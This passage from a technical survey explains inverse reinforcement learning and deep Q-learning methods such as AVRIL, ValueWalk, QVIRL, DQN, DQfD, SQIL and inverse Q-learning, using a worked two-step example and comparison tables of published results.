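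If every reward is a free parameter, both models can fit any choice probabilities that are all above zero. The observer then cannot tell from the data which model is right, and has to decide whether the noise represents errors the expert fails to anticipate or circumstances it will respond to.

### A likelihood method without transition probabilities

The early softmax methods in machine learning either required the transition probabilities or assumed that transitions were nearly deterministic. *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Jain, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019) removed the need for transition probabilities by computing action values with a form of Q-learning. For each guess at the reward weights, the algorithm runs Q-learning updates and tracks how each action value changes with each weight. It then uses those derivatives to adjust the weights so that the expert's choices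 become more likely.

The maximum in ordinary Q-learning has kinks, so Jain and colleagues tried two smooth replacements. Q-averaging uses the plain average of the next state's action values, and Q-softmax uses their average under the softmax policy. Neither gives the soft action values of Rust and Ziebart. With the true rewards of the two-step example, Q-averaging values the second state at 1 and "continue" at 0.9, so it predicts that the expert usually leaves. Q-softmax values them at 1.762 and 1.585, leaving out the contribution of the shocks.

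They compared both versions with a model-based maximum likelihood method and with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning. One test was a 5 × 5 grid with blue cells that the expert avoided. The other used 12 recorded trajectories of drivers on a Californian freeway who often accelerated as another car tried to merge. The table shows the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, where higher is better.

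| Method | Grid, no noise | Grid, 10% noise | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-averaging | −29.3 | −40.5 | −1,891 |
| Q-softmax | −40.4 | −57.4 | −1,915 |
| Model-based likelihood | −36.5 | −45.1 | −1,927 |
| Relative entropy | −43.6 | −72.1 | −1,920 |

Q-averaging had the best score each time, but these scores measure fit to the same trajectories the methods learned from. Its inferred rewards were less convincing. On the grid without noise, the model-based method gave blue cells a weight of −49, while Q-averaging gave them about zero because the expert never entered one. With noise, the expert sometimes slipped into a blue cell, and Q-averaging gave those cells a weight of +151. A learner without transition probabilities or other trajectories could not distinguish these accidents from deliberate visits.

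### Searching over action values

The softmax methods from machine learning described so far all start with a guessed reward and compute its action values. Computing the reward from the action values, as CSI and RCAL do with the inverse Bellman operator, takes much less computation. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, did this for rewards that depend only on the state. They trained a neural network to output the reward of a state plus its discounted optimal value, $f(s) = r(s) + \gamma V^*(s)$. The action values are then averages of $f$ over the possible next states, and the reward is $f(s) - \gamma \max_a Q(s,a)$. Any $f$ gives a reward and action values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the algorithm can maximise the softmax likelihood without solving a forward problem. It still needs transition probabilities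 for the states involved. In their tests, the inferred reward became more accurate at first and then less accurate as the likelihood kept rising, which suggests that the network was overfitting.

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to Bayesian inference with a method called AVRIL. They wanted to learn from medical records, where a learner cannot try out treatments and training a deep Q-network thousands of times is impractical. AVRIL trains one network for the action values and another that gives a mean and variance for each reward. It maximises, over recorded transitions from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$,

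$$\sum \Big( \log \pi_Q(a \mid s) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big) \Big).$$

The first term is the softmax likelihood of the expert's action. The second keeps the reward distribution $q$ close to the prior $p$, and the third ties $q$ to the reward implied by the action values. The formula uses the next recorded action instead of a maximum, and the action values are not soft. With a standard normal prior, the second term acts like a penalty on the square of the implied reward, much as RCAL penalises its absolute value.

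Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on intensive care records, where it predicted whether doctors would use a ventilator and, in a harder version, whether they would also give antibiotics. In both versions it had higher accuracy and average precision than the other methods tested, including behavioural cloning and RCAL. The inferred reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. On three simulated control tasks, AVRIL reached the expert's level, though it sometimes needed more demonstrations than specialised imitation methods. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) later adapted AVRIL's objective to language models.

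AVRIL learns only one set of action values, which understates the uncertainty about the reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) returned to Monte Carlo sampling to get the full posterior. Its algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes action values and computes the rewards they imply. It then evaluates the prior on those rewards and the likelihood on the action values, with a correction factor for the change of variables between $Q$ and $r$. Each step is differentiable, so the sampler can use gradients to make large moves that it is still likely to accept.

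On small grids, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk gave matching posteriors, but ValueWalk was faster. The table shows how many seconds each method took per effectively independent sample. It also includes a version of PolicyWalk that uses ValueWalk's gradient-based sampler.

| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.8 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
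| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9.0 | 246.4 |

The posterior also shows which rewards remain uncertain. On the smallest grid, the goal had a true reward of 10, but the demonstrations were also consistent with a mildly negative reward, since the expert might have gone to the goal to escape worse rewards elsewhere. AVRIL's distributions were much narrower and gave almost no probability to the true rewards of the goal and of an obstacle.

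On AVRIL's three control tasks, ValueWalk reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations. Its training took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL's took 1 to 5 minutes. *Walking the Values* therefore recommends ValueWalk partly as a reference for checking faster methods.

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues used it that way to test QVIRL, their faster method. QVIRL describes the optimal action values with a joint Gaussian distribution, which captures how they vary together. These correlations matter because a softmax likelihood leaves the level of a state's values uncertain, so errors in those values tend to move up or down together. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, but QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian, combining two actions at a time. It can then compute an approximate reward distribution without sampling.

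They ran all three methods on 100 random grids with five short demonstrations each. An accurate 90 per cent interval should contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained it 89 per cent of the time and QVIRL's 90 per cent, but AVRIL's only 52 per cent. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, policies based on the average inferred reward scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL.

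On Atari games, QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, which learns a single soft action-value function. QVIRL predicted held-out expert actions much better than IQ-Learn, with a log-likelihood of −2.1 against −12.4 in Pong and −5.2 against −9.0 in Space Invaders.

Good uncertainty estimates also help a learner decide where to ask for the next demonstration. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk for this after finding a variational method's estimates unreliable. When Bajgar and colleagues repeated the comparison on random grids, QVIRL improved almost as quickly as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. In a lunar lander simulation too large for ValueWalk to serve as a reference, QVIRL's requests led to much better landings than random requests.

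## Deep Q-learning meets demonstrations, 2013 to 2019

AVRIL, QVIRL and IQ-Learn all use neural networks to represent action values, and researchers first learned to train such networks on the forward problem. Researchers working on the forward and inverse problems soon began to borrow each other's methods. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations added the large-margin loss to an algorithm that receives rewards, while soft Q imitation learning ran a forward algorithm on demonstrations with made-up rewards.

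### Deep Q-networks

A table of action values is useless for a video game whose state is a screen image, because the learner almost never sees the same image twice. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a convolutional network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and has one output for each joystick action, so a single pass gives the value of every action in the current state.

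Training minimises the squared temporal-difference loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \,\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\theta$ are the network's weights and $\theta^-$ is an earlier copy of them that the gradient step leaves alone. The expression inside the square is the bracketed term of the Q-learning update. A gradient step therefore moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the same target as before, but it also changes the values of other states and actions that share the same weights.

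The network supplies part of its own target, a practice called bootstrapping. Mnih and colleagues cite results from the 1990s showing that bootstrapped values can diverge when Q-learning uses a nonlinear approximation or learns from behaviour other than its own policy's.

A version of the two-step example with every reward set to zero shows how. Suppose a single weight $w$ determines all the action values, with $w$ for "continue", $2w$ for "collect" and 0 for the other two. The correct weight is 0, but the learner starts with $w = 1$. The target for "continue" is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an update raises $w$. This also raises the value of "collect", which moves the target further away. Each update on "continue" adds $0.8\alpha w$ to the weight, and each update on "collect", whose target is 0, subtracts $4\alpha w$. The weight therefore grows without limit if the learner updates "continue" more than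 five times as often as "collect". This would happen with the record of an agent that always continues at the first step and quits more than 80 per cent of the time at the second.

DQN reduces this danger in two ways. It stores its most recent transitions in a replay buffer, which held a million frames in 2013, and trains on random batches of 32. These batches are much less correlated than consecutive frames, which are nearly identical. They also mix data from many past policies, so the training data doesn't change abruptly whenever the policy does. In 2015, a second version added a target network, a separate copy of the weights that supplies the targets and changes only every 10,000 steps. In the one-weight example, a target network would slow the growth but not stop it, because each new copy would set a higher target than the last. Mnih and colleagues had no convergence guarantee either,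 but they saw no divergence in any of their experiments.

The agent explored by taking a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of its ten million training frames. Otherwise, it took the action with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that one learning rate would work for all games.

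DQN used the same network and settings on seven Atari games. It outperformed all earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three, averaging 168 to the human's 31 in Breakout, 470 to 368 in Enduro and 20 to −3 in Pong. It was far behind the human in games that need longer plans, such as Seaquest, where it scored 1,705 to the human's 28,010. Even so, its values in Seaquest tracked events sensibly, jumping when an enemy appeared, peaking as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and falling back once the enemy was gone. By 2020, a system had succeeded on 57 Atari games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

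### Soft Q-learning

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, trained a network on soft action values instead. Their agent maximises reward plus $\sigma$ times the entropy of its choices, so it chooses by softmax, and the soft value of a state is $V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$. With $\sigma = 1$ this is the model Rust and Ziebart used to infer rewards from choices, but soft Q-learning starts from rewards and produces choices. The designer sets $\sigma$, and the soft values approach the hard ones as it shrinks. In the two-step example, the second state has a hard value of 2 and a soft value of 2.127 with $\sigma = 1$ or 2.009 with $\sigma = 0.5$.

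The training loss is the squared temporal-difference loss with $V(s')$ in place of the maximum. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted to control robots, whose actions are continuous, so they replaced the sum over actions with an integral. They estimated the integral from sampled actions and trained a second network to draw actions approximately from the softmax policy. In simulations of swimming and walking robots, the method explored better, and a policy learned on one task was a good starting point for another.

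Rawat and Rust explain why soft values help with exploration. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so the agent keeps trying them all, as Q-learning requires, without a separate rule for exploration. Applying a softmax to hard values would add randomness too, but an agent with soft values also seeks out states where it will have several good options.

### The forward and inverse problems compared

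| | Forward problem | Inverse problem |
|---|---|---|
| Data | transitions with rewards, $(s,a,r,s')$ | the expert's states and actions, sometimes with other transitions $(s,a,s')$ |
| Reward | an input | an output, either explicit or implied by Q |
| Level of Q | fixed by the rewards | fixed by an added assumption, such as a penalty, a prior or a known reward |
| Untried actions | the learner can try them | the expert's choice suggests they are no better |
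| Acting in the environment | usual, but some methods use a fixed record | needed by some methods, while others use only the record |

The losses used by forward and inverse methods can be more alike than their data. Piot and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that RCAL's penalty on the implied reward is the error in the Bellman optimality equation when every reward is zero. A forward learner that minimised this penalty alone could set every action value to zero, but RCAL's large-margin loss on the expert's choices rules out that solution.

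Rewards fix the level of Q in the forward problem, but sometimes only weakly. Rawat and Rust describe a learner whose values are all too high by a constant $C$. In a problem that never ends, this changes the Bellman error by only $(1-\gamma)C$, so with a discount factor of 0.99, values that are too high by 10 produce an error of just 0.1. The policy is unaffected, because every action's value is too high by the same amount. In the inverse problem, the expert's choices give no information about the level, and the error in Q can differ from state to state, which distorts the implied rewards.

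Forward and inverse learners also differ in what they can learn about untried actions. A DQN agent that has never left the first state can try leaving and observe the reward. A forward learner with only a fixed record cannot, so its value for "leave" is whatever the network outputs. An inverse learner can at least infer that a competent expert who never left had a reason not to. A forward learner can use this inference too, if some of its data come from an expert.

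### Rewards and demonstrations together

Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, used expert examples as constraints in approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the action values of the current policy and improving that policy. A year later, Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, objected that an early policy may be nothing like the expert's. Its action values then conflict with constraints that favour the expert's actions. They fitted the optimal action values directly, by minimising

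$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big( r_j + \gamma \max_a Q(s'_j,a) - Q(s_j,a_j) \Big)^2 + \lambda\, J_E(Q),$$

where $J_E$ is the large-margin loss on the expert's choices. An optimal expert's choices agree with the optimal action values, so the two terms mostly pull in the same direction. Unlike DQN, the method adjusts the value of the next state as well as $Q(s_j,a_j)$ to reduce the error. The sampled error is biased when transitions are random, but a correction for this made no difference in their experiments.

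On 100 Garnets with sparse rewards, this method and Kim and colleagues' performed about equally well. Both beat a classifier that used only the demonstrations and a policy iteration method that used only random transitions with rewards. On the Highway simulator, this method clearly beat Kim and colleagues'. It built its action values from 30 small trees, while theirs had to estimate 3,645 separate values from little data.

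### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, applied the combination to deep networks. Their concern was that DQN plays terribly for millions of steps before it improves, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a data centre or a car. Such systems often have records of an earlier controller, human or machine, that did a reasonable job. Their algorithm, DQfD, trains on those records for 750,000 updates before it takes its first action. The loss has four parts:

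$$J = J_1 + J_{10} + J_E + 10^{-5} J_W.$$

- $J_1$ is the squared temporal-difference loss with one change. The current network picks the best next action and the target network supplies its value, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate.
- $J_{10}$ is a similar loss that adds up ten observed rewards before it uses an estimated value, so that later rewards affect earlier states sooner.
- $J_E$ is the large-margin loss, with a margin of 0.8.
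- $J_W$ penalises large network weights, to limit overfitting on a small set of demonstrations.

Without the large-margin loss, training on demonstrations alone can fail badly. Suppose the record contains only "continue, collect", with rewards of 0 and 2, and the untrained network gives "leave" a value of 6 and "quit" a value of 5. The temporal-difference loss correctly moves "collect" towards 2. But it moves "continue" towards 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because the highest value in the second state is the arbitrary, untrained value of "quit". The agent would then choose "leave" in the first state, or "quit" if it started in the second.

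The large-margin loss limits the value of "quit" to 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the maximum is the value of "collect", and the value of "continue" settles at the correct 1.8. "Leave" can then have a value of at most 1. Observed rewards determine the values of the expert's actions, but the loss sets only an upper limit on the values of the others, so −10 for both "leave" and "quit" would satisfy it as well as their true values of 1 and 0.

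After this pre-training, the agent acts for itself, and the rewards it receives can correct its values for untried actions. It adds its own transitions to the replay buffer but never deletes the demonstrations, and the large-margin loss continues to apply to them. This can preserve an expert's mistakes. Suppose leaving was actually worth 2.5, so the expert was wrong to continue. If the squared errors for the two actions and the large-margin loss have equal weight, the total is lowest with "leave" at 2.0 and "continue" at 2.3, and the agent repeats the mistake. In this example, it would leave only if leaving were worth at least 1 more than continuing.

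### Results on Atari

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. A human played each game between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. They compared DQfD with an improved DQN trained without demonstrations and with a network trained only to imitate the human. They also replaced DQN's reward clipping with a logarithmic scale, because clipping gave a reward of 25,000 in Private Eye the same value as a reward of 10.

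The main benefit was better early performance. DQfD scored higher than the improved DQN over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the improved DQN needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat pure imitation in 39 games and the best human demonstration in 14, so the large-margin loss did not limit it to the human's level of play.

The table shows each algorithm's average score over its best three million steps in six of the games.

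| Game | Best human demonstration | DQfD | Improved DQN | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |
| Pong | 0 | 10.7 | 16.7 | −20.4 |
| Gravitar | 13,400 | 1,685 | 2,796 | 248 |

By this measure, DQfD had the higher score in 20 games and the improved DQN in 22, so demonstrations gave no general advantage in the long run. They helped most in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random exploration rarely finds a reward. DQfD beat the best previously published score in 11 games, but in four of those, including Gravitar, the improved DQN scored even higher.

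Hester and colleagues then tested DQfD on Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert with parts of its loss removed. Without the large-margin loss, the agent scored much lower at first and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt early performance nearly as much. Two earlier methods that put demonstrations in the replay buffer without an imitation loss did much worse than DQfD. A third, which used a softmax classification loss instead of a margin, came closer to DQfD.

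DQfD is still a forward method, because every demonstration includes the game's rewards. It uses the large-margin loss from imitation learning to handle actions that the demonstrations don't cover. If every reward were zero, the one-step and large-margin losses together would closely resemble RCAL, with a squared penalty instead of an absolute one. The rewards can also come from a learned model, as in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which ran DQfD on transitions that had no rewards of their own.

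### SQIL: a forward algorithm with assigned rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, did without a reward model. Their method, soft Q imitation learning, gives every transition in the demonstrations a reward of 1 and every transition the learner produces a reward of 0. It then runs soft Q-learning on equal amounts of both. With the default weights, the loss is the sum of two average squared soft Bellman errors, one over the expert's transitions and one over the learner's own:

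$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s') - 1\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $V$ is the soft state value with $\sigma = 1$. The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities or the true reward, but it has to act in the environment.

These rewards encourage the learner to copy the expert in states that appear in the demonstrations. Because action values include later rewards, the learner also has an incentive to return to those states after it strays. Behavioural cloning provides only the first incentive. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) provides both, but its reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Such classifiers can be hard to train, especially on images.

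Reddy and colleagues derive SQIL from a regularised form of behavioural cloning, which they adapted from RCAL. It replaces the large-margin loss with the softmax likelihood and penalises the square of the implied reward. Write $x = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ for the implied reward of a demonstrated transition. Its contribution to the loss is

$$-\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big) + \lambda x^2 = \lambda\Big(x - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)^2 + V(s) - \gamma V(s') - \frac{1}{4\lambda}.$$

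The squared term on the right is a soft Bellman error with a constant reward of $1/(2\lambda)$, which is 1 when $\lambda$ is one half. With a discount factor of 1, the differences $V(s) - V(s')$ cancel along each demonstration and leave only the value of its initial state. Regularised cloning is therefore SQIL plus a penalty on that initial value. The reward of 1 depends on the regularisation weight $\lambda$, not on the task.

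Reddy and colleagues changed the learner's starting position to test whether it could recover from unfamiliar situations. In Car Racing, they turned the car to face across the track, which never happened in the demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, they started the craft somewhere the expert had never been. The table gives average reward for Car Racing and the success rate for Lunar Lander.

| Method | Car Racing, usual start | Car Racing, new start | Lunar Lander, usual start | Lunar Lander, new start |
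|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 698 | −45 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Regularised cloning | not tested | not tested | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Cloning did as well as SQIL from the usual starting states. From the new ones it failed almost completely, driving straight into the grass, while SQIL steered the car back onto the road. SQIL needed both its own experience and information about transitions to cope with new starting states. In Lunar Lander, its success rate from the new start fell to 0.12 when it trained only on demonstrations, and to 0.41 when a discount factor of zero removed all information about transitions. Reddy and colleagues had expected regularised cloning to match SQIL, but it did worse, and they suggest that the extra penalty on the initial state's value is the cause.

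SQIL also beat cloning and GAIL on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and roughly matched GAIL on two simulated robots. The Atari comparison used a corrected version of GAIL. The original always gives positive rewards, which encourages an agent to stay alive. It did better than SQIL on Breakout and about as well on Space Invaders.

### What SQIL's action values measure

SQIL produces a soft action-value function, but only for the rewards it assigns. Its values measure how soon and how often an action will lead the learner to match the demonstrations. In the two-step example, suppose the expert always continues and collects. At first, the learner's data contain few copies of the expert's actions, so the average reward for those actions is close to 1. As the learner improves, it adds more copies with a reward of 0, so the average falls. The table shows the values at both stages, assuming the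 learner's data eventually reflect its final behaviour.

| | True | SQIL, early | SQIL, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of leave | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of continue | 1.8 | 2.18 | 1.48 |
| Value of collect | 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Value of quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value lost by leaving | 0.8 | 2.18 | 1.48 |
| Value lost by quitting | 2 | 1 | 0.63 |

SQIL ranks the expert's actions correctly at both stages, but its values make leaving a worse mistake than quitting, although quitting is worse under the true rewards. If the reward for collecting were 200 instead of 2, the expert would behave the same way, so SQIL's values would not change. SQIL's rewards also don't transfer to a changed environment. If the door to the second state were locked, "continue" would still have a positive reward and "leave" would have none, so an agent that replanned with these rewards would prefer "continue".

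Reddy and colleagues left recovering the expert's reward to future work. They also had no proof that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations, and the two-step example shows that it need not. Suppose the expert is the softmax agent, which collects 88 per cent of the time in the second state. If the learner behaved identically, each action would appear equally often with a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. Both actions in the second state would then be worth one half, so the learner would collect only half the time. In practice, Reddy and colleagues stopped training once the loss stopped falling, and found that the shrinking rewards did not hurt performance.

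## Inverse Q-learning, 2020 onward

SQIL's action values are based on rewards that the algorithm assigns. Inverse Q-learning instead infers rewards from how often the expert chooses each action, and computes action values in the process. Maximum entropy methods solve a forward problem for every candidate reward. The algorithms in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) avoid this inner loop by solving the expert's decision problem only once. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues also claimed that the simplest version recovers the expert's true reward by direct calculation. That version recovers the expert's policy and the differences between action values, but leaves one number in every state undetermined.

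### Inverse action-value iteration

The simplest version, inverse action-value iteration, needs the transition probabilities and the probability $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ of each of the expert's choices. It assumes that the expert makes softmax choices over hard action values, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model. As in Hotz and Miller's inversion, the difference between two log-probabilities is then the difference between two action values. Each action value is a reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so subtracting that discounted value from each log-probability leaves only a difference between rewards. For this purpose, define

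$$\eta(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Then $r(s,a) - r(s,b) = \eta(s,a) - \eta(s,b)$ for every pair of actions. Kalweit and colleagues average this equation over the $n-1$ alternatives to each action:

$$r(s,a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \ne a} r(s,b) = \eta(s,a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \ne a} \eta(s,b).$$

With one such equation per action, each state has a linear system of $n$ equations in $n$ unknown rewards.

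The right-hand side depends on the values of later states, so the algorithm starts with the final states. Where every action ends the episode, $\eta$ is the log-probability, and the algorithm can solve immediately for the rewards, which are also the action values there. It then works backward through the states that lead to those it has solved until it reaches the start. If the agent can return to earlier states, no such order exists, so the algorithm sweeps through all the states repeatedly until the values converge.

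In the two-step example, suppose the expert chooses by softmax over the true hard action values, so it collects with probability 0.881 and continues with probability 0.690. In the second state, the log-probabilities differ by 2, so the reward for collecting must exceed the reward for quitting by 2. A least-squares solver that returns the smallest solution gives rewards of 1 and −1, which makes the second state worth 1. In the first state, the log-probabilities differ by 0.8 in favour of continuing, but the value of the second state already contributes 0.9. The reward for continuing must therefore be 0.1 below the reward for leaving, and the smallest solution is −0.05 and 0.05.

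| | True | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for leave | 1 | 0.05 |
| Reward for continue | 0 | −0.05 |
| Reward for collect | 2 | 1 |
| Reward for quit | 0 | −1 |
| Value lost by leaving | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value lost by quitting | 2 | 2 |
| Reward for continuing minus reward for leaving | −1 | −0.1 |

The inferred action values reproduce the expert's choice probabilities exactly, and both losses are right. All four rewards are wrong, and so is the difference between the two rewards in the first state.

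### The claim to recover the true reward

Kalweit and colleagues wrote that if the data come from the assumed softmax distribution, the method recovers the true reward in closed form. Their own appendix shows why this cannot be right in general. In it, Kalweit and colleagues prove that the system's matrix has rank $n-1$ and that a solution always exists, which a solver such as least squares can find. But a system with $n$ unknowns and rank $n-1$ has infinitely many solutions whenever it has one. Here they are

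$$r(s,a) = \eta(s,a) + c(s),$$

where $c(s)$ can be any number. Adding the same amount to every reward in a state changes none of the differences that the equations constrain.

The least-norm solution sets $c(s)$ so that the rewards in each state average zero, which would be correct if the expert's true rewards did too. In the second state the true rewards average 1, so the state's inferred value is 1 too low. The future value of "continue" in the first state is then underestimated by 0.9, and the calculation adds the missing 0.9 to the action's immediate reward. An error in one state's value thus causes errors in the reward differences between actions in earlier states.

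If somebody locked the door to the second state and the agent replanned with these rewards, it would correctly leave, but leaving would be only 0.1 better than continuing. If leaving were worth 0.5 instead of 1, the same calculation would give 0.2 for continuing and −0.2 for leaving, so the agent would walk up to the locked door.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020), one reviewer took the method to assume that the rewards in terminal states are known. In the example, knowing the rewards of 2 for collecting and 0 for quitting would help, because the reward difference in the first state then comes out at the correct −1. But the least-norm rewards there would be −0.5 for continuing and 0.5 for leaving instead of 0 and 1, and in a longer problem this error would distort the states before it. The method needs one known reward in every state, not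 just at the end.

Another reviewer asked whether the repeated sweeps converge when the problem has loops. Kalweit and colleagues appealed to the convergence of ordinary value iteration. For the least-norm version, a short calculation confirms that they do. Writing $V(s)$ for the highest inferred action value in state $s$, the condition that rewards average zero gives

$$V(s) = \max_a \log \pi_E(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_a \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \frac{\gamma}{n} \sum_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

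This has the form of the equation for the value of a uniformly random policy, with the first two terms as the reward. It has a single solution, and each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

The softmax assumption is hard to test. Kalweit and colleagues prove that for any expert policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, some set of action values reproduces it exactly. They describe the assumption as a restriction on Q-functions, not on expert policies. The method can therefore fit an expert who chooses actions in a completely different way, but the action values it recovers won't be the ones the expert used.

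The method also fails when the expert never takes a particular action, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Kalweit and colleagues therefore add a small constant to zero probabilities. If the expert always collects, a constant of 0.01 makes the action value of collecting about 4.6 higher than that of quitting, and a constant of 0.0001 makes it about 9.2 higher. For a deterministic expert, the designer's choice of constant thus sets the gap in action value, much as the margin does in large-margin methods.

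### Learning from samples

Inverse Q-learning, the sampled version, drops the transition probabilities. The equation for one action's reward involves $\eta$ for all the other actions, and each $\eta$ includes the value of whatever follows that action. A recorded transition shows what followed only one of them. The learner therefore keeps a separate table, the shifted Q-function $Q^{\text{Sh}}(s,a)$, which estimates the discounted value of the next state without the immediate reward. For each recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, it makes four updates:

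1. Count the action, and estimate $\pi_E$ in state $s$ from the counts.
2. Move $Q^{\text{Sh}}(s,a)$ towards $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.
3. Compute $\eta(s,b) = \log \pi_E(b \mid s) - Q^{\text{Sh}}(s,b)$ for every action $b$, and move $r(s,a)$ towards the value that the linear equation gives.
4. Move $Q(s,a)$ towards $r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.

The last step is the ordinary Q-learning update with an inferred reward in place of an observed one. If an action never appears in the record, its shifted value keeps its initial value. An initial value of zero happens to be right for "leave", which ends the episode, but would be wrong for an action that leads to a valuable state.

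Sampling also changes which of the possible rewards the learner finds. Suppose the estimated choice probabilities are already correct, the rewards start at zero and the steps are small. In the second state, the learner updates "collect" 88 per cent of the time, so the reward for collecting accounts for 88 per cent of the adjustment. The rewards settle at 1.76 for collecting, −0.24 for quitting, −0.54 for continuing and 0.24 for leaving. They imply the same choice probabilities as the least-norm rewards, but the reward difference in the first state is −0.79 instead of −0.1.

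For continuous states, deep inverse Q-learning replaces the tables with neural networks. One network estimates the reward, one estimates $Q$ and one estimates the shifted values. A classifier replaces the counts, learning from the demonstrations the probability that the expert takes each action. Like a deep Q-network, the algorithm uses a replay buffer and target networks, with one target network for each of the three estimates. After every update, it moves each target network's weights slightly towards the current weights instead of copying them at intervals. The $Q$ network uses the squared temporal-difference loss, with the reward network's output in place of the game score.

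The classifier alone is a behavioural clone. If every network fitted perfectly, a softmax over the learned $Q$ would give exactly the classifier's action probabilities. The other three networks would therefore not improve the imitation in the expert's own environment, but they are useful when the task changes.

### The Objectworld comparison

Kalweit and colleagues tested their methods on Objectworld, a grid of 32 by 32 cells with 50 coloured objects. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and 30 per cent of its actions send it in a random direction. Cells near objects of two particular colours have a positive reward, cells near only the first colour have a negative one, and the other colours don't affect the reward. The main data set contained 1.7 million transitions, or about 1,700 per cell.

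They measured value error by comparing the expert's policy with the policy the inferred reward produces, evaluating both under the true reward. They also tested a maximum entropy variant that takes only one step of value iteration in its inner loop, and repeated the comparison with a greedy expert.

| | Inverse action-value iteration | Inverse Q-learning | Maximum entropy | Maximum entropy, one inner step |
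|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax expert, value error | 0.09 | 1.47 | 11.58 | 4.33 |
| Softmax expert, time | 1.77 minutes | 21.06 minutes | 8.08 hours | 12.2 hours |
| Greedy expert, value error | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 2.96 |
| Greedy expert, time | 0.04 hours | 0.7 hours | 5.18 hours | 5.94 hours |

The new methods are much faster because they have no inner loop. The one-step variant was slower than full maximum entropy because it needed many more rounds, even though each round took less computation.

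The difference in accuracy is harder to interpret. The softmax expert's choices came from hard action values, as the new methods assume, while maximum entropy methods assume soft ones. One NeurIPS reviewer called the comparison possibly unfair for a similar reason. With the greedy expert, the new methods lost that advantage but still had much smaller errors. The maximum entropy methods also used rewards that were linear in the features, which may have hurt them on a reward that depends on combinations of colours.

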